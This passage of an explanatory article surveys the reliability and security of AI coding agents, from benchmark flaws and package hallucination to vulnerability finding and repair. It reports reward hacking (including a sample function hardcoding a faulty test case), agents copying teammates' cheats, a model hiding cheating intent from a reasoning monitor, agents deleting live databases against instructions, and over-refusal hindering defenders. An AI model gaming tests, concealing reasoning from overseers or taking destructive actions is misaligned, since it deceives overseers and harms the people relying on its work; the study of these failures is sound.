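A program outside the model can label anything an agent produces from a stranger's issue as untrusted, and refuse to send private data or change code on the basis of it. This works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, provided the labels and rules are correct. It also makes agents less useful, because a project that wants an agent to fix bugs reported by strangers has to let untrusted text influence its code at some point.

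For the same reason, neither narrow permissions nor a sandbox can stop a hijacked agent from misusing the access its job requires. An agent allowed to edit a login page can add a vulnerability to it without leaving the sandbox or accessing a password, so someone still has to catch the flaw before the page goes live.

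## Unreliable output: failed tasks, gamed tests and invented packages

An agent can get its work wrong even when nobody has attacked it. Researchers usually measure this with functional tests and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes every test. It is calculated the same way as secure-pass@k, except that insecure attempts also count if they pass the tests.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and two pass. Pass@1 is 40 per cent. The five attempts form ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70 per cent. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 64 per cent, which is too low because it includes drawing the same failed attempt twice. Researchers average the result over all the tasks in a benchmark.

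### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified

Each HumanEval problem asks for one short Python function. According to *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), models' success rate on coding prompts rose from 25 per cent in June 2021 to 96 per cent by April 2024. The benchmark can't show which model is better when nearly every model passes it.

HumanEval has also been public for years, so models have probably seen its answers. Kadam found a sign of this when testing ways to improve code quality. For the two strongest models in the main comparison, almost every technique lowered the score on HumanEval+, a version with more tests, by up to 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training had ended, none of the techniques made a clear difference. The HumanEval+ scores may have dropped because a model that remembers an answer can only do worse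 when a technique makes it change that answer.

SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real work instead. Each task is a GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code to resolve it. Hidden tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to Kadam, the leading system solved 97 per cent by 1 September 2026.

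OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark by then. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had engineers look for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In one task from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

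To test for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that revealed it. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their repairs. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact repair, including line numbers.

These findings make the 97 per cent score hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, and a system with that score fails only 15. It must therefore have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model can sometimes pass such a task by guessing what the maintainers did, but passing is much easier if it has memorised their fix.

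OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the best pass rate on the 731 public ones rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken. Human engineers put the figure at 34.1 per cent.

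The faults in SWE-bench Pro can make scores too low or too high. Overly strict tests fail correct programs, but the engineers also judged that the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks was weak tests, which an incomplete solution could pass. No single benchmark has replaced it. Kadam lists several that companies now report with new models, including DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode.

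Even sound functional tests rarely cover speed, readability or security. In older studies that Kadam describes, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human solutions, and analysers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs written by ChatGPT.

### Passing tests without solving the task

A coding agent can also pass a test by exploiting the test itself, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a function should add up a list of prices, but one test wrongly expects 5 for the list `[2, 2]`. An agent could write:

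```python
def total(prices):
    if prices == [2, 2]:
        return 5
    return sum(prices)
```

This passes every test, but the special case for `[2, 2]` makes the program wrong. Agents can also edit the tests or look up the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

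*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up this behaviour from one another. Each problem in the 17 experiments had one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write special cases for them, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected".

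Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 33 per cent cheated in the first round when working in teams, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

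Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams working on problems easy to cheat on would have had more cheats in their records. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

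| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat helped only partly. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents seem to learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and to learn the method even from a rejected one. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

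Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12 per cent after three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next.

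Warnings against cheating worked much less well when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted. In teams, 82 per cent of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the earlier cheat had no label.

About 80 per cent of the 20,111 agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the network results may not hold for other models. The ranking of models is also uncertain. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and the tests could not be passed honestly. OpenAI's audits show that such tests exist in real projects, but nobody has measured how often agents encounter them in ordinary use.

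Training a model not to cheat can also backfire. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

### Code that gets harder to change

Most software needs changes for years after somebody first writes it, so code that works today can still be costly if it is long or badly organised. In the study of projects that adopted Cursor, which Kadam describes, the researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

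effect = (change in projects that adopted Cursor) − (change in projects that did not)

For example, if warnings rose by 30 in the adopting projects and by 10 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20. In the real study, development became much faster at first, but the gain didn't last. Analyser warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. The extra complexity may partly explain why the gain faded, since complicated code takes longer to change. However, projects choose when to adopt a tool, and they may have changed in other ways at the same time.

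SlopCodeBench tests the same problem directly by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most cases the code became more verbose and its structure got worse with each extension. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code, but it then deteriorated just as fast. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects and scored twice as high on the measure of structural decay.

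Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that stronger models write more maintainable code. But when models had only one attempt, telling them to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model in the main comparison. Training may be partly responsible for long-winded code. Singhal and colleagues found that when people's preferences guide a model's training, much of the improvement in its score comes from longer answers, though they did not study code.

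### Libraries that do not exist

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download ready-made libraries, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A Python programmer does this by typing `pip install` and the package's name. Package hallucination occurs when a model recommends a package that does not exist.

This is normally a nuisance, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names, and publish malicious packages under them. Anyone who follows the same suggestion from a model installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

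Attackers can exploit an invented package name only if models repeat it, and they often do. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43 per cent of the prompts and never for 39 per cent. Always choosing the most probable token wouldn't solve the problem, because some invented names are the model's most likely answer.

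In their main experiment, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The prompts came from popular questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and from descriptions of widely used packages. The researchers compared the 2.23 million package names with lists from the two registries and found that 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones.

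Installation commands appeared in only about 7 per cent of the outputs. The researchers got most of the names by asking the model which packages the code or task needed, so the figures partly measure how well models answer that question.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, but took the package names directly from their answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented. The open-weight DeepSeek model's rate, 4.8 per cent, was within the range of the four closed models. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package published under any of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

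These rates are lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package, so a module that is missing from PyPI under its own name may still be real. Churilov tested models without web access, and an agent that can search a registry may make fewer mistakes.

Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 39.2 per cent for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights across four programming languages, and 35.6 per cent in Python alone. Spracklen and colleagues had measured 13.63 per cent for a DeepSeek model of about this size. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the prompts and on how researchers extract package names.

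### Have attackers used invented names?

On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, registered the npm package `react-codeshift`. Eriksen writes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a language model had made up the name, and that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. His empty package was soon being downloaded, in some cases by agents. Aikido traces the name to a single commit of 47 AI-written skill files (instructions for agents) and thinks the model combined the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. People then copied the files without checking them.

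Eriksen claimed the invented package name before an attacker did. In July 2026, other researchers showed that they could use invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*). Both cases show that the attack is practical, but neither involved a criminal.

Churilov found that by November somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April 2026, and that at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Nobody has shown that the attackers picked any of these names because language models suggest them. More than half of the 104 names that all five models invented differ from a real package's name by a single character, so an attacker hoping to exploit ordinary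 typing errors might choose them too.

### Checking a package before installing it

The usual advice, to check that a package exists, does not protect against an attacker who has published a package under a name the model invented. The check catches only invented names that nobody has published, which are harmless because the install would have failed anyway.

An existence check also misses real packages that do something other than what the code needs. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the wrong names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. The detector's first stage, an existence check, missed these names, but its second stage, a classifier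 that uses the name and the package's registry details, caught them.

A person can do much the same in a minute by checking who publishes the package, when it first appeared and whether the project's official documentation uses that exact name. The last check is the most useful, because an attacker can write a convincing description but usually can't change another project's documentation. For agents that install packages unattended, a company can restrict installation to an approved list. This slows the work, but it means a person reviews each package before it can be installed.

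### Agents that delete data

Some commands do damage immediately, whereas a bad package can be stopped before installation. In July 2025 an agent from the vibe coding tool Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the tool. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. The agent later wrote that it had panicked and ignored instructions, but explanations that models give afterwards are weak evidence of the cause.

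A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the company's live database. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for one.

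The account comes mainly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that Railway let a single request delete a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The agent's access token worked on both live and test systems. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware.

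Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes permanent. The delay gives customers time to notice a mistake made by a person or an agent. It would not help someone who discovers the loss more than 48 hours later, so developers still need backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete, and a test token that cannot access live data.

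## Finding and repairing vulnerabilities with language models

Language models can also search existing code for flaws and repair what they find, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Researchers first treated the search as a classification task in which a model reads one function and labels it vulnerable or safe. Training the model requires thousands of correctly labelled functions, which are hard to get.

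### Where the labels come from

Most vulnerability datasets start from repairs. A project's history records which functions programmers changed to fix a vulnerability. Big-Vul and DiverseVul collected these repairs automatically and labelled the old version of every changed function "vulnerable", and the new versions and all unchanged functions "safe". Devign had people judge by hand which changes concerned security, but still labelled every function in a chosen change "vulnerable".

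A repair often changes code that was never at fault. If programmers add a length check to one function and then adjust three others that call it, a rule that labels every changed function as vulnerable will label four functions instead of one.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people check 50 of the functions labelled "vulnerable" in Devign, and only 24 per cent of the labels were correct. They cite earlier checks that found 25 per cent correct in Big-Vul and 60 per cent in DiverseVul. In Big-Vul, 12.7 per cent of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. Some functions appeared twice with opposite labels.

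Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. They counted a function as vulnerable if it was the only one a security fix changed, or if the official description of the CVE pointed to it. In samples, 86 per cent of labels from the first rule and 92 per cent from the second were correct. They also removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than the models were trained on.

Researchers usually score these detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

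F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

StarCoder2, with 7 billion weights, scored 68.26 per cent on Big-Vul but only 3.09 per cent on PrimeVul. Retraining it on PrimeVul raised the latter score only to 18.05 per cent. PrimeVul's cleaner data may not explain the whole drop, because vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision even if the detector is no worse.

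A test on matched pairs avoids that problem. Each of the 564 pairs contained a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which shared at least 80 per cent of their text. The retrained StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in 2.3 per cent of pairs and called both safe in 88.3 per cent. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing. These models are old, but the result shows that a high score on the earlier datasets meant little.

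### Why rare flaws defeat an accurate detector

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. (Both rates are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 556 | 139 |
| Safe | 1,261 | 23,955 |

The detector classifies 94.6 per cent of the functions correctly, but only 556 of its 1,817 warnings, or 31 per cent, are correct. A program that labelled every function safe would be 97.3 per cent accurate but would find no vulnerabilities.

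If only one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, a detector that catches 80 per cent of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones would give 80 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones across 100,000 functions. Its accuracy would be 95 per cent, but a developer would have to read about 63 warnings to find each real flaw.

Ding and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many flaws a detector misses when it is allowed to flag at most 0.5 per cent of safe functions. At that limit, the retrained StarCoder2 missed 89.6 per cent of the 695 flaws, finding about 72 and raising up to 126 false alarms.

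A single function may also not contain enough information to classify it as vulnerable or safe. Whether its input is safe depends on the code that calls it, which this kind of classifier is not given.

### Confirming a flaw by triggering it

An agent can read a whole project and run it. It looks for suspicious code, works out how outside input could reach it, and writes an input that should make the program fail. It then runs the program with a sanitiser, a tool that detects errors such as writing outside a block of memory. If the program fails as predicted, the agent can attach that input to its report as evidence. This removes many false alarms but takes far more computing.

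The American defence research agency DARPA tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. In August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored tasks came from 24 open-source C and Java projects, in which the organisers had placed 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the contest so that models could not have memorised them. A correct repair earned up to six points, and an input that proved a vulnerability existed earned up to two.

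Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Team Atlanta led by this much mostly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The fourth-placed system was more than 90 per cent vibe-coded.

The researchers later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws to see what the language models had added. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 C flaws but only four of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Models helped most when the task showed which lines had just changed or when the input had to follow a strict format such as PDF.

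The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten real projects and repaired 12 of them.

### Counting what frontier models find

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of that count.

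| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The 202 repairs were under 1 per cent of all findings but roughly a tenth of those reported to maintainers. In September only 2,096 findings were marked as reported, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the number of repairs a staggering failure, but this is partly unfair because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the count of repairs leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

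It is also unclear how many findings are real vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2 per cent. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Results from one project cannot establish the overall rate, and some of the rejected reports may still describe ordinary bugs.

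The CVE list provides firmer evidence. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. AI searching as a whole has probably had a much larger effect. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June alone, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Claude later found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, and some of these findings led to repairs in OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*).

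### Reviewing changes before they are merged

It is cheaper to catch a flaw before it enters a product. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested in October whether agentic code review can do this. They used 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They traced each known flaw back to the change responsible. Where possible, they confirmed the link by running the same input on three versions of the project: before the change, after the change and after a repair. The input had to trigger the flaw only in the version with the change and without the repair. People decided the 48 cases that automatic checks could not settle.

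Each agent received the change, its description and the rest of the project, with no hint about the flaw and no web access. To score, it had to explain the cause of the flaw, not just point to the right line. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations.

| Model | Flaws explained correctly | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
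| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 judged its own work, but replacing it with an older judge changed only seven of its 265 results, in both directions.

In 68 per cent of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge rejected its explanation. For example, one change to curl caused part of the program to use memory it had already released. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. Such a report might lead a developer to the real flaw, or it might lead them to fix the wrong thing and assume the problem is solved.

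Running the model inside specialized security software did not reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

The study does not measure false alarms. Every change in the main test contained a flaw, whereas most changes in real projects do not. The agents also reviewed a repaired version of each change, but the judge's verdicts on these do not show whether an agent wrongly reported the repaired flaw or whether its other warnings were correct. A team therefore cannot tell from these results how many false reports it would have to read for each real one.

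### Patches that pass the tests and still fail

An agent that has found a flaw can also try to repair it. The usual check is to rerun the program on the input that crashed it and see whether it crashes again. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed in September that passing this check is weak evidence of a correct repair.

Shen and colleagues built 213 repair tasks from past vulnerabilities in 32 C and C++ projects. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the original programmers' repairs, which suggests that the models had memorized them. The team therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not simply patch the place where the program failed.

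A patch had to stop the original crash and other crashes from the same flaw. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests and give the same output on harmless inputs as a correctly repaired version. The table shows five of the 11 agents.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
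| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Theori's system | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 per cent passed every check. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised the best agent's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent.

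The patches that stopped the crash and still failed fall into a few types.

| What the patch does | Example | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a check at the place where the program crashed | In the chemistry program RDKit, Codex enlarged one list, but the same bad values still overflowed others | other crashing inputs |
| Stops the crash but produces wrong results | In Assimp, which reads 3D models, Claude Code's new loop changed the number of faces in a model | comparing outputs |
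| Deletes the feature | In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Trail of Bits' system removed the code that reads details of encrypted connections | comparing outputs or the project's tests |
| Rejects too much | The program refuses valid input along with the harmful kind | harmless inputs |

The misplaced check was the most common, accounting for 41 of Codex's 81 failures of this sort.

These tasks are deliberately harder than average, so agents probably do better on everyday repairs. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the contest's flaws, even though the crash report often pointed directly to the cause. An older version of Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them wrong. In a small experiment by Surikov on automatically repairing newly written code, 15 to 22 per cent of fixes introduced a new analyser warning.

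About 7 per cent of the Codex patches that passed even Shen and colleagues' stricter checks still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place. A maintainer also has no correct repair to compare a patch with. Comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one can reveal accidental changes, but somebody has to decide which changes the repair was meant to make.

### The race to repair

Language models have made finding flaws much easier, but people still have to confirm reports, test patches and install them. Software companies took an average of 52 days to fix a reported vulnerability in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero cited by Shen and colleagues. In the meantime, somebody else may find the same flaw. The rise in duplicates in Anthropic's count suggests this now happens often, and the other finder could be an attacker.

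Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, so customers have to install it quickly. In the WordPress case described earlier, the American authorities listed the flaw as exploited four days after its publication.

Installing fixes in a hurry has its own risks. In November 2026, several major American systems failed within a week. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed the failures on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times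 as many as a year earlier. These accounts rely on statements by officials and outside experts, so they do not establish the cause of each outage.

Making more repairs could cause more failures, even if every patch were as well tested as before. Suppose one repair in 500 breaks something important. That would happen about once every eight months at 60 repairs a month, and more than twice a month at 1,200.

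An organisation could install urgent patches immediately and test the rest for longer. Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, which supports this approach. However, that number may be low because people repaired the flaws in time, and nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

Livshits argues that attackers keep an advantage even if defenders search their own code with AI. Failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none, and an attacker with a better model or more patience may search where the defender did not. Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that a failed search is weak evidence. If their eight agents had missed flaws independently, the expected number missed by all eight would be about 0.05, but the actual number was 23. Models tend to miss the same flaws, so running several is less thorough than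 it seems.

Defenders also have advantages, because they can search for vulnerabilities before release, they know what the program is supposed to do, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models probably depends on how quickly repairs reach users, and software that nobody maintains won't be repaired.

### Limits on access and what they cost

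The same abilities help attackers, who reportedly used AI in the WordPress attacks. AI companies respond by training models to refuse some requests, filtering others, and reserving their strongest tools for approved users. Anthropic began by giving access to its 50 or so partners, widened access in June, and in October merged Glasswing and another programme into one with three levels of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

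Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they repair flaws before attackers get similar tools, and that may be soon. In October, GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model for security work, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, and anyone can run an open-weight model without its maker's filters. GLM 5.3 found about as many flaws as the best closed models in Yang and colleagues' test. But finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack, so the test does not show that GLM 5.3 is as useful to criminals as the closed models.

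Refusals also hinder legitimate security work, because defenders and attackers make some of the same requests. To confirm a flaw or test a repair, a defender needs an input that triggers the flaw. If a model describes a suspected flaw but refuses to help demonstrate it, the maintainer receives an unconfirmed report and has to produce that input by hand.

When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be honest, just as most of a vulnerability detector's warnings can be false. If 100 of 10,000 security requests were malicious, a filter that blocked 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others would stop 90 malicious requests and 495 honest ones. These numbers are invented, and there is little public evidence about the real ones or about how much work refusals create for defenders.

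Verifying users reduces the problem for security companies and large software makers, which can prove who they are and why they need access. A volunteer who maintains a small library in their spare time may find this harder to prove, and may have nobody to help with the reports that other people generate with models.
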